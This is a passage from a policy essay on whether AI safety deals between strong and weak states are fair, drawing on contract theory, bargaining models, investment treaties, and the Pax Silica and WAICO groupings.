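Nearly any theory of contract would condemn the stronger state for falsely claiming that its tests found a danger at the planned size. Silence about the tests is harder to judge. Anthony Kronman, whose account Dagan and Dorfman discuss, would let people withhold information they worked to acquire, because forced disclosure might discourage people from producing it. Courts have also tended to favour disclosure mainly of facts that someone learned casually.

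The country has a better argument under Dagan and Dorfman's theory. It can't get the information itself, the results concern the main reason for the deal, and providing a summary would be a small burden on the stronger state. The stronger state presumably ran the tests to protect itself rather than to win a better bargain, so having to share the results would probably not stop it from testing. The stronger state may have a good reason to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. In that case, it could show the results to an evaluator that both sides trust, or agree to end the monitoring unless a later review confirms the danger.

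The stronger state may be honest but unsure, because experts disagree about many AI risks. It should then say how uncertain its estimate of the risk is. The weaker country also has information to share, such as who will rent its computers.

Dagan and Dorfman think the law of duress is too narrow for parties in desperate circumstances, because it can also be seriously unfair for a stronger party to take advantage of distress that someone else caused. But they accept that simply cancelling such deals may drive the stronger party away, as it might drive rescuers away from a shipwreck.

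Dagan and Dorfman therefore see a larger role for legislators, who can set limits in advance. Thirty-five American states have laws against charging excessive prices for necessities in an emergency. Chip exporters could do something similar by publishing standard safety conditions for orders of each size, so that a desperate buyer gets the same terms as any other.

The theory applies to states only by analogy, because it concerns duties owed to individual people. It doesn't cover contracts between two companies or fully address contracts with governments. A government can hire experts or ask another country's AI safety institute for advice, while a severely ill person bargaining alone may be unable to get such help. The analogy is much stronger for a country with three AI specialists than for a country with many, such as Canada.

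### Whether TRIPS was a treaty of adhesion

The most developed attempt to apply these ideas to a treaty concerns intellectual property. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) sets minimum standards for protecting patents, copyright and trademarks. It came into force in 1995 as part of the package that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Adolf (2001) writes in *Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights and Developing Countries* that developing countries had generally opposed any initiative for stricter rules.

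The law professor Donald Harris argued in *Carrying a Good Joke Too Far* (2006) that TRIPS was a *treaty of adhesion*. He took the term from the contract of adhesion, a standard form that one party writes and the other can only accept or refuse. Industrialised countries pushed for the standards and threatened trade sanctions to back them. A country that refused TRIPS couldn't join the WTO, and so would lose its guarantees of access to foreign markets. Harris proposed that WTO panels read unclear provisions in favour of developing countries, much as courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it.

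Treaty interpretation is a realistic place for such an argument. Turk (2010), in *Bargaining and Intellectual Property Treaties*, observes that intellectual property treaties often mention policy concerns or use terms so vague that interpreters have to consider those concerns. WTO members themselves addressed one such concern in the 2001 Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health. An AI agreement that requires "adequate" security would similarly let interpreters ask what is reasonable for a poor country.

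Calling TRIPS a treaty of adhesion may understate what developing countries got. Yu (2020), in *TRIPS and Its Contents*, sets out the case that the agreement is flexible, that it does not make national laws uniform and that developing countries have improved. The poorest members also got longer to comply. Developing countries accepted TRIPS as one part of a larger bargain, so judging its fairness without counting what they gained in the rest is misleading.

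Applying the contract doctrine of unconscionability to treaties raises broader objections. The Vienna Convention allows a state to challenge a treaty's validity only on the grounds it lists, and unconscionability isn't one of them. No international court has general authority to rewrite unfair terms. States can also form coalitions and delay a text for years, whereas a consumer can't negotiate with a software company. And interpreting an unclear clause against the party that drafted it is difficult when dozens of governments helped to draft it. These objections count heavily against treating unconscionability as a way out of a treaty, but an assessor can still use the doctrine's two parts, the process and the terms, to judge whether the treaty is fair.

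Sol Picciotto's defence of TRIPS in *Defending the Public Interest in TRIPS and the WTO* (2002) raises the non-worseness puzzle again. Picciotto accepts that the agreement has serious defects, but argues that without it developing countries would be even more exposed to sanctions and coerced bilateral deals. That gives a developing country good reason to prefer TRIPS to nothing, but it is a poor defence of the terms if the alternative is bad only because the same powerful states would apply wrongful pressure.

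### Dividing the gain from a compute-sharing deal

Suppose two states could pool their computing capacity. Without a deal, the weaker state would get $10 billion in benefits and the stronger one $60 billion. With a deal, they would get $100 billion in total, a gain of $30 billion. Splitting that gain equally would give each state an extra $15 billion, bringing the weaker state to $25 billion and the stronger one to $75 billion.

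Now suppose the stronger state wrongfully cut off chips it had promised, and that the weaker state would otherwise have had 25 without a deal. Measured from 25 and 60, cooperation adds only 15, and splitting that equally gives the weaker state 32.5 and the stronger one 67.5. The 15 that the weaker state gained in the first calculation only restores what the cut-off took from it. The stronger state gets 75 in that calculation instead of 67.5, so it gains 7.5 by breaking its promise.

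| Starting point | Weaker state without a deal | Stronger state without a deal | Gain to divide | After an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the cut-off | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 and 75 |
| Without the cut-off | 25 | 60 | 15 | 32.5 and 67.5 |
| Without the cut-off, if it also earned the stronger state 5 | 25 | 55 | 20 | 35 and 65 |

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) sets out the theory behind this kind of split. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their no-agreement positions. If the weaker state receives *x*, the stronger one receives 100 − *x*, and the product is (*x* − 10) × (40 − *x*). The product is highest when *x* is 25, where it equals 225. It is 200 when *x* is 20 or 30.

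Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions. No other agreement may be better for one side without being worse for the other. Parties in identical positions must get identical results. Changing the scale on which one party's benefits are measured must not change the outcome. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen must not change it either.

Nash's solution divides money equally only if each extra billion is worth as much to a party as the last. Suppose the benefit to the weaker state grows with the square root of what it receives, so that the first few billions matter most. The solution then gives it about 23.6 billion instead of 25 billion, because it has more to fear from losing the deal.

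The solution is more useful for predicting a bargain than for judging one, because it takes as given what each party would have without an agreement, whether the party earned that position, was born into it or created it by breaking a promise. Stone explains that a party can increase its bargaining power by making the other side's alternative to an agreement worse, or by making it seem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection to David Gauthier's way of dividing gains, which is that a party may have a better alternative only because it was lucky.

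An equal split of the gains can be unfair even when nobody has done anything wrong. A surgeon entitled to half the benefit of an operation could charge a dying patient nearly everything the patient owned. Wertheimer's market test avoids that result, but it is hard to apply to a compute-sharing deal that only two states can make. For such a deal, an equal split is a reasonable starting point if the assessor first corrects the baseline for any wrongdoing.

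The correction is more controversial if a third country cut off the chips. Stone thinks contract law should cover the exploitation of background injustice as well as of missing alternatives. Aditi Bagchi argues that people should not take advantage of an injustice even if they didn't cause it. On her view, the stronger state should probably accept 67.5 whoever cut off the chips, because the other 7.5 comes from the injustice. It would still gain from the deal. But the longer ago the injustice happened, the harder it is to estimate the baseline. For example, nobody can say with much precision how many data centres a country would have today if it had never been a colony.

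### Who should pay for safety

Negotiators also have to divide the cost of inspectors, secure buildings and tests. Suppose three countries share a monitoring system that costs $120 million a year and prevents harm to all of them. The large country has 90 per cent of their combined income, does 95 per cent of their risky AI training and receives 60 per cent of the benefit. The middle country has 9 per cent of the income, does 5 per cent of the training and receives 30 per cent of the benefit. The small country has 1 per cent of the income, does none of the training and receives 10 per cent of the benefit.

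| Standard | Large country pays | Middle country pays | Small country pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Capacity to pay | $108 million | $10.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Contribution to the risk | $114 million | $6 million | $0 |
| Benefit received | $72 million | $36 million | $12 million |

Equal shares are simple and give each country the same claim to a say in how the system works. But they are hard to defend here, because the small country would pay 90 times as large a share of its income as the large one.

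Capacity to pay avoids this problem, and governments can estimate it from published figures. But a rich country that trains no risky models could owe more than a poorer one that trains many. It also gives developers no reason to reduce the danger.

Weaker parties that contribute to the risk have a reason to accept obligations, in line with the common belief that people should pay to prevent harm from their own activities. But contribution is hard to measure. For example, a small country may host a data centre where a foreign company trains a dangerous model. The company chose to train the model, but the country earned money from the data centre and could have refused. Splitting the cost between them seems fairer than charging the country for all of it.

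Charging countries according to how much they benefit seems reasonable when they are buying protection from a natural hazard. It seems less reasonable when the danger comes from someone else's conduct, because potential victims then have to pay not to be harmed. The charge also depends heavily on how the benefit is measured. A poor country with a large population would owe the most if lives were counted. It would owe less if property were counted, but its losses would then be treated as less important.

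For AI safety, the best starting point is probably to divide costs by each party's contribution to the risk, with a limit based on its capacity to pay. Costs that can't be traced to any party's conduct, such as those of a shared training school for inspectors, could be divided by capacity to pay alone. Treaties can reflect these differences through differentiated obligations.

Changing who pays for the safety duties can also correct an unfair division of gains. The invented country of eight million people kept only $10 million of the $210 million joint gain because it paid $90 million for those duties. If the stronger state paid instead, the country would gain $100 million and the stronger state $110 million, and the inspectors could do the same work.

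## Deciding whether the weaker party gains, and compared with what

Even a country that gets a fair share of the gains from a deal may end up worse off than it was a year earlier, so an assessor also has to ask how it would have fared without the deal.

### How accepting a duty can help

Accepting a duty can persuade a wary supplier to sell, and it can also restrain rivals who accept the same duty. Suppose two neighbours compete to host data centres, and both would like to require security checks that cost each operator $5 million a year. If only one requires them, operators may move to the other. If both accept a duty to require the checks, neither loses business to the other, unless one of them signs but doesn't enforce the checks.

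G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, is the best-known example of a company making commitments to get access to American technology. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the UAE, and American officials worried that G42's ties to Huawei and other Chinese companies could expose American technology to China. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. G42's investment fund also sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance.

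In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and take a seat on its board. According to the announcement, the two companies had made a binding agreement on the secure and responsible development of AI, backed by assurances to the US and UAE governments. The announcement doesn't mention Chinese equipment or explain who may inspect what. Most of the public evidence that G42 removed the equipment comes from G42 and from officials who spoke to reporters.

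The chips came later. In November 2025 Microsoft said its own data centres in the UAE had received the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips under Biden administration licences, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September. Also in November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much more powerful GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

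G42 probably gained a great deal compared with refusing, since Washington was unlikely to license large sales to a company full of Huawei equipment. The deal looks less favorable compared with 2022, when G42 could buy from both the United States and China. It now has more American chips and investment, but it no longer has a second supplier.

It is also hard to tell how much of the access came from the commitment. By the time G42 got its own chips, the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and a president who was keener on chip exports had taken office. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, answered a question about the two countries' AI partnership by praising the UAE's courage during the war with Iran. If the access is partly a reward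 for political loyalty, it is less secure than it would be if it depended only on passing inspections.

The Commerce Department gave G42 and Humain, a six-month-old Saudi company, the same allowance on the same day. G42 had spent two years cutting its Chinese ties, but on this measure it had no advantage over its newer rival.

### How a club can make joining rational and harmful

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber explained why states join international institutions that leave them worse off than before. He pointed out that when strong states have go-it-alone power, some members may cooperate voluntarily without expecting to be better off than they were before the institution existed. The usual explanation of voluntary cooperation assumes that every member expects such a gain.

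Suppose two large states and one small country trade chips freely. The small country gets benefits worth 20 a year, and the large states get 100 between them. The large states then consider forming a club that shares chips only among members with costly security systems. If the small country stayed out, it would get 8, because its old suppliers would no longer sell to it, and the large states would get 120. If it joined, it would get 13 and the large states would get 125.

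The small country should join, since 13 is better than 8, but it would still be 7 worse off than before the club existed. The large states could pay it 7 to make up the loss and keep 118, more than the 100 they started with. They have little reason to offer this if the small country is going to join anyway.

This works only because the large states gain from forming the club even if the small country refuses to join. Suppose smugglers could use the small country to get around the club's controls, and a club without it would therefore give the large states only 95. The large states would then be better off not forming the club, and the small country could hold out for at least the 20 it already had. An assessor should therefore find out how well the stronger parties would do without the weaker one before accepting that they would go ahead without it.

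Gruber's main examples were the European Monetary System and the North American Free Trade Agreement. On his account, Mexico would have preferred to have no regional free trade agreement. After the United States and Canada made one in 1988, Mexico risked losing trade and investment to Canada, so it asked for a deal of its own. But President Carlos Salinas also wanted to stop his successors from undoing his market reforms, so his government may have gained even compared with the years before 1988. People in the same country can also have different baselines, since a Mexican car exporter and a maize farmer had different things to lose.

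Gruber didn't regard this as coercion. The states that form a club may threaten nobody and may not even care whether others join. The small country could probably complain of coercion only if it had already been promised supply.

For AI safety, the small country's outcome can also be compared with what it would have had if nobody had formed a club. If poorly secured chips were likely to lead to serious cyberattacks, its benefits might have fallen from 20 to 10 within a few years anyway.

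| What the country compares its 13 with | Value | Result of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Its position before the club | 20 | 7 worse |
| Refusing after the club has formed | 8 | 5 better |
| The next few years if nobody formed a club | 10 | 3 better |

A government deciding whether to sign should compare 13 with 8. Someone judging whether the club harmed the country should compare 13 with 10, because the 20 would have been lost anyway. Stronger states have an incentive to exaggerate the fall from 20 to 10, so they should have to provide evidence for it.

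### Why developing countries signed investment treaties

Like clubs, competition among weaker states can produce a bad result from sensible choices.

A *bilateral investment treaty* protects companies from one country that invest in another. It usually requires the host government to compensate investors if it takes their property, and lets them bring claims before an international tribunal. In the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries campaigned at the United Nations against a traditional rule that required "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation. They largely won in 1974, when the General Assembly adopted a charter that left compensation mainly to national law. Yet many of the same countries later signed treaties that protected investors at least as well as the rule they had rejected.

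In *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* (1998), the law professor Andrew Guzman argued that less developed countries (LDCs) sign such treaties because they compete for foreign investment. A foreign company that builds a mine can't take it home again, so a government may promise good treatment beforehand and seize the mine afterwards. Investors expect this and may stay away. A treaty makes the promise more believable, which gives the country that signs it an advantage over other countries with similar mines. When the others sign too, the advantage disappears, but all of them still have their treaty duties.

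The table shows the benefits to two similar states, with the first figure for State A.

| | State B holds out | State B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds out | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| State A accepts | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

If State B holds out, State A gets 7 by accepting and 6 by holding out. If State B accepts, State A gets 3 by accepting and 2 by holding out. State A therefore does better by accepting in either case. The same is true for State B, so both accept and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held out. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It leaves both states worse off even though neither government has made a mistake and no investor has threatened anyone.

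Guzman thought that developing countries as a group had some of the bargaining power of a monopoly. If they all held out, investors who wanted their copper or oil would have to accept the countries' terms. He accepted that the treaties might make the world richer, since they allowed investments that mistrust would otherwise have prevented. He objected to how much of the gain went to investors.

The argument works well if countries are competing for a roughly fixed amount of investment. But if the treaties attract enough new money, both states might get 8 by accepting, and there would be no dilemma.

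Later research supports the point about competition. Zachary Elkins, Guzman and Beth Simmons found in *Competing for Capital* (2006) that countries were more likely to sign investment treaties after their economic competitors had done so.

The evidence that the treaties attracted investment is much weaker. In a World Bank study, Mary Hallward-Driemeier (2003) examined twenty years of investment from rich countries into thirty-one developing ones and found little sign that treaties increased it. Eric Neumayer and Laura Spess (2005) used a larger sample and found that developing countries with more treaties received more investment. Such results are hard to interpret because a country that is opening its economy may sign treaties and attract investors for the same reason. Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki (2021) combined the results of 74 studies and concluded that the average effect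 was small enough to treat as zero.

If they are right, many governments accepted the duties in return for an advantage that hardly existed. Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett suggest in *When the Claim Hits* (2013) that governments often signed without understanding the risks. They found that developing countries generally became more cautious only after an investor had brought a claim against them. Claims against other countries had much less effect, even though anyone could have read about them. Pakistan signed the world's first investment treaty in 1959, but Poulsen describes elsewhere how its attorney general had to look up investment treaties on the internet in 2001, when a Swiss company brought the first such claim against the country.

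An AI safety obligation could repeat this pattern. Countries competing for chips and data centres may try to outdo each other by accepting broader inspections, and the supplier will have no reason to stop them. Their governments may also not learn the cost of compliance until after they have signed.

However, a safety duty can produce a benefit that investment treaties don't. Suppose that when both states accept, their inspections prevent attacks that would have lowered each state's payoff by 4. If only one accepts, the attackers use the other state's data centres and the inspections prevent very little. When both accept, each gets 7 instead of 3, which is better than the 6 they would have had by holding out, so the competition between them leads to a good result. An assessor needs to know whether a duty reduces a danger to the countries that accept it, since a useless duty would leave them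 in Guzman's trap.

### When unequal competitors would enter an AI treaty

So far the weaker party has had little influence over whether the arrangement goes ahead. A country behind in a race to build powerful AI may have more, because the leader could have reasons to want its agreement.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models a treaty between two major powers. The treaty would rely on AI chips with a built-in security processor that can prove how someone has used the chip or block forbidden uses. Each power can keep to the treaty or secretly break it to get ahead. If the other power finds out, the treaty collapses and both race.

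In the model, each power gets a value of 1 if the treaty holds, *U* if it wins a race, and 0 if it loses the race or a catastrophe harms both sides. If the probability of catastrophe in a race is *d* and a power's chance of winning is *w*, its expected value from racing is *U* × (1 − *d*) × *w*. It should keep to the treaty if that is less than 1.

Their example sets *U* at 1.5, meaning that a power would value total dominance only 50 per cent more than sharing the world with its rival. It sets *d* at 10 per cent, based partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Racing is then worth 1.35 × *w*, so a power should keep to the treaty if its chance of winning, *w*, is below about 74 per cent.

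Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to enter the treaty as another round of the same game, in which the leader starts with a higher chance of winning. They conclude that even a power with an 80 per cent chance of winning may want to join, given plausible values. But with the values in their own example, it wouldn't join, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it, which is more than joining would be. It would join if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, or if it valued winning at less than about 1.39.

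Otherwise the laggard could offer concessions to make the treaty worth more to the leader. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, the laggard expects only 0.27 from a race, so it has a lot to gain from a treaty worth 1. If the two sides' payoffs are comparable and the laggard can transfer some of its own to the leader, giving up slightly more than 0.08 is enough, which leaves the laggard with almost 0.92. It might make this transfer by accepting stricter inspections than the leader or a smaller share of the world's AI chips.

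The leader could ask for more than the minimum needed to get it to join. The treaty raises the two parties' combined value by 0.65 compared with a race, and splitting that gain equally would give the leader about 1.4 and the laggard about 0.6. The laggard would then give up 0.4, five times the minimum. It would still be much better off than in a race, but whether it should have to give this up depends on how the leader got ahead.

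These figures depend on the assumptions and are very sensitive to *U*. If winning were worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe stayed at 10 per cent, a power with a 56 per cent chance of winning would prefer to race. Aarne and Petrie also accept that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is tolerable, the laggard has less to fear from a race and should offer less to avoid one.

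The model leaves out countries that aren't in the race, such as the Philippines. Neither power needs to offer such a country anything to start the treaty, unless the country could undermine the treaty by hosting a secret data centre. The country would probably gain from a treaty that prevented a catastrophe, but it would be joining on terms that others had set.

Some designs would give the weaker party more influence after it joined. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips whose rules expire unless a set of *approvers*, such as the member states, sign an update. If an update needed signatures from most approvers, a group of weaker states could refuse to sign until the others agreed to share the benefits more equally or adopt stricter safety rules. Two of three approvers could also use this power to make demands of the third. If no update arrived, the chips could fall back on basic rules that allow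 ordinary uses but no advanced AI research. A country that only runs other people's models would then lose little by refusing to sign, while a major power would find the restriction unacceptable. But Aarne and Petrie expect such a fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

### What Pax Silica's members have promised and received

Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, is a useful test case because countries can join it easily and the United States controls much of what members need.

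The *Pax Silica Declaration* isn't legally binding and commits its signatories to very little. They share a "vision" of deeper economic partnership, encourage joint projects and "understand the importance of cooperation" on protecting sensitive technologies. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology. The declaration doesn't require them to test AI models, admit inspectors or share computing capacity, and it doesn't promise a particular number of chips.

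According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026 and India in February, followed by Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway in the spring. The European Union and ten more countries, including Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, signed in one week in June. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

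Pax Silica's members depend on each other to very different degrees. Japan and South Korea make parts and materials that American chip companies would struggle to replace. Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security* points to the UAE's energy, which data centres need in large quantities. The Philippines mainly offers minerals, land and workers, which the United States could also find elsewhere. If members later have to accept stricter export controls, Japan will be much better able than the Philippines to negotiate them.

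Most of the benefits so far are still plans. MLex's *US launches critical minerals fund under new initiative* reports that the United States has launched a $250 million fund for critical minerals projects abroad. DigiTimes describes a voluntary group of investors that expects to include Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek. In June Helberg announced a scheme to speed up members' shipments through Panama, which The National reported would start soon. None of this shows that a weaker member has received chips it couldn't otherwise have bought.

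Singapore's experience suggests that membership doesn't guarantee easier access. It was one of the seven founders, yet in November 2026 the United States added it to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Singapore may still get those licences more easily than an outsider would, but the declaration doesn't entitle it to them.

The Philippines has been offered something more specific. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports plans for a 4,000-acre industrial centre for advanced electronics, which would be the first such site in any member country. Local critics fear that it will damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities. In May, the head of the government agency responsible for the land said that the United States had asked for the site to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic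 immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied asking for immunity. In November the Philippines had not yet signed the detailed agreement, although it expected to by the end of the year. Evidently, it could still reject particular terms after signing the declaration.

It is unclear whether Pax Silica is a case of go-it-alone power. The United States could certainly have started it without most of the present members. But there is little evidence that it has made outsiders worse off, since American export controls were tightening before it existed and don't appear to depend on membership. The speed at which countries joined looks a little like Guzman's competition for investment, but it could equally mean that they saw a possible benefit and almost no drawback.

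The burdens of membership may grow. On 15 November, the ten countries that had joined by the end of February signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and resolved to set up working groups, with proposed topics including supply chains, security and AI policy. If these groups write detailed security rules, members that joined later, such as the Philippines and Norway, may have to accept a finished text or leave a group around which their companies have started to invest.

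A weaker party can also risk giving up safety duties it might have wanted to impose. In June, 35 countries signed a related statement on "AI opportunity", which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. If a developing country later wants to require safety tests from foreign AI companies, those companies may cite the statement against it. The statement probably has no legal force, but a government that needs American investment may not want to argue.

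### Whether weaker states do better by negotiating together

A weaker state can improve its terms by improving its no-agreement position, even if it never uses the alternative. In the chip club example, the small country had 8 outside the club and 13 inside, because its joining created a total gain of 10 that the two sides split equally. If another supplier raised the country's outside position to 12, the total gain from joining would fall to 6, but an equal split would leave the country with 15.

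One way to do this is to negotiate together. In Guzman's table, the two states would get 6 each instead of 3 if they could agree to hold out, but each can get 7 by breaking the agreement first. Suppose they expect to face the same choice repeatedly, and once one of them accepts alone, both will accept in every later round. The state that accepts alone gains 1 in that round but loses 3 in each later one. Holding out is then worthwhile if, after each round, the chance of another is at least one in four.

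That chance seems easy to reach, but the calculation assumes that each state can see what the other has signed, and secret terms make cheating easier. A very large order can also make the first round worth much more than later ones, and a government facing an election next year may not care about the fifth round.

The Andean Pact shows how members can leave such an agreement or weaken it. In 1970 Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru adopted common limits on foreign investors, including a limit on the profits they could take out of the country. Chile's military government wanted more foreign investment and left the pact in 1976. The remaining members gradually relaxed the limits, and in 1987 they replaced them with rules that left most decisions to each country.

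Mark Carney's proposed coalition of middle powers would face the same temptation. Even the European Union, which has far stronger institutions than the Andean Pact, didn't approach Pax Silica as a single negotiator. Sweden signed in March and Finland in April, before the Commission signed for the EU in June. This may not have mattered, because the declaration required so little of them, but it would matter a great deal if members were negotiating over inspections or chip quotas.

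A coalition is strongest when its members control something the stronger party needs. A group of countries that only buy chips can threaten to buy fewer, but an exporter with a long waiting list won't be very worried. If the group includes a country that makes essential chip-making equipment, the exporter has more to lose. But that country will also have the best chance of getting a good deal on its own, so the others may have to pay it to stay.

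### Whether a state can gain by standing between the great powers

Some states may be able to make themselves useful to both the United States and China. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that the two countries can't reliably check each other's AI capabilities or promises, because advanced models are hard to understand even for their developers and both governments have reasons to keep them secret. Trust then depends on audits, certificates and other procedures, which a third country with good technical institutions could provide.

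Tran calls such countries *technological swing states* and discusses South Korea, Singapore and India. They can delay commitments until they see which technology and rules win, align with one power on some issues but not others, or translate between the two powers' rules. If Washington and Beijing both accepted a Singaporean laboratory's safety tests, each would have a reason to treat Singapore well.

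The argument is plausible, but all three countries have signed both of the Pax Silica declarations. This fits Tran's idea of aligning only on some issues, since neither text prevents them from dealing with China. China may still find it harder to accept them as neutral, especially if the new working groups coordinate export controls. The great powers can also talk without a broker. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that they announced an AI dialogue in September. They might want a third party to check the promises they make to each other there, but they would need only one or two. Most developing countries have neither the laboratories nor the relationships to compete for that role.

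### What China's AI organisation offers

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a more realistic option for many weaker states. China launched it in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) counts 37 members by August, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and reports that any state can join. No member of the G7 or the EU has joined, according to The Business Times.

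WAICO's members chose as their priorities training and technical cooperation, matching countries that need AI services with suppliers, and supporting the United Nations. A Council of members makes the decisions. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying at the launch that every nation "needs a seat at the table". WAICO gives its members a seat, but the United States is not a member.

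Membership in WAICO doesn't replace a supplier of computing power and AI models. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) describes the most concrete offer so far, which is 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. These could make a country better at negotiating, since more of its officials would understand what they are signing, but they don't give it computing capacity. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's first summit an Iranian official was still calling for affordable access to computing power and AI models, which suggests that members don't yet have it through the organisation.

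China can improve a weaker state's position without WAICO. Its companies publish capable models that anyone can download, and a country with a copy can keep using it whatever the two governments decide later. The country still needs chips, but running a model takes far fewer than training one. For a country that mainly wants AI in its schools and hospitals, these models may be worth more than membership of either group.

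A country that installs a lot of Chinese equipment to gain leverage may instead weaken its position with the United States. G42 found that its Chinese equipment was an obstacle to getting American chips. Joining WAICO seems much safer for now. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. The countries that the United States added to its licence list in November also don't fit a pattern of punishment for joining WAICO. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil belong to WAICO, but Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and Thailand belongs to neither.

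SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. If a country's data centres, models and trained staff all came from China, it would have replaced one dependence with another. Having a second supplier improves a country's bargaining position only while it can still turn either one down, and that choice is likely to be hardest to preserve in the small countries that need it most.

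## Whether a safety duty can bind those who did not freely agree

Much of what people owe each other doesn't come from a promise. A man who stores explosives in his flat wrongs his neighbours even if he never agreed not to. States may also owe each other duties they never agreed to. The laboratory in the first section that was about to release a model for making pathogens would wrong the people it endangered even if no treaty prohibited the release.

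A safety duty can't require avoiding all risk to others, because then nobody could drive a car. Drivers impose small risks on each other, and most people accept this because they benefit from driving and impose similar risks in return. Suppose a country of eight million people trains a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, nearly all abroad. The developer would keep most of the profit, and the people at risk could neither avoid the danger nor count on compensation. A duty not to impose this kind of risk seems about as well founded as any duty between strangers.

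Real cases are harder because nobody knows the probability. If it were 1 in 10 million, the expected toll would be one death, and the model might save more than one life in hospitals. The duty is therefore clearest for grave dangers that most informed people recognise, and much less clear when people disagree over whether an ordinary data centre needs monitoring.

### What this changes in the earlier tests

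In the earlier example, a country promised inspections after a stronger state cut off chips it had agreed to supply. Even if the promise isn't binding because it was coerced, the country must still keep its data centres from producing a catastrophic model. If its new government sends the inspectors home, it has to guard against this in some other way, perhaps with its own inspectors or a neighbour's evaluators.

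This duty is narrower than the promise. It requires reasonable precautions against a serious danger, which may include allowing inspections when outsiders have no other way to know that they are safe. It doesn't require the country to admit one particular state's inspectors, or to open a hospital that runs on ordinary chips to inspection.

The weaker country owes the safety duty to the people at risk, including its own citizens. The stronger state may insist on the duty because it is one of the potential victims, but this doesn't entitle it to anything more. Similarly, if a man keeps explosives, his neighbour may demand that he remove them, but may not also demand $1,000. If a chip exporter asks for safety measures and also for investment in its own data centres, it needs a separate justification for the investment.

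A weaker country can't sell its compliance. A government that offered to stop a pathogen model in return for 50,000 chips would be making a threat, because the people at risk are entitled to have it stop the model without being paid. A poor government may still ask for help with the cost.

Whether the terms are fair also depends partly on which duties the country already owed. The invented country in the first section received chips worth $100 million a year and accepted duties that cost it $90 million. Suppose $30 million of that cost pays for security that anyone with such chips ought to have. The country can fairly complain about the other $60 million, which includes the cost of the hospital inspections, but not about the $30 million.

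### Whether human rights law already requires regulation

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They start from the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and several regional treaties protect. In their view, states recognise this right so widely that it is customary law and binds even states that have not joined the treaties.

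The right to life forbids governments to kill people arbitrarily. It also requires them to protect people from threats from other sources, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to natural disasters and to a waste site near people's homes. Companies have no direct duty under human rights law, but a state has to regulate companies operating on its territory.

Uncertainty about the risk is a harder problem. In some cases the European court has asked whether the authorities knew of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life, and nobody can show that AI far beyond human ability poses such a risk. Druzin and colleagues rely on the *precautionary principle*, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, endorsed a precautionary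 approach to environmental threats in 2019. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for environmental damage abroad that begins on its territory. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must keep assessing the risks of AI and set up a legal system to license and supervise it.

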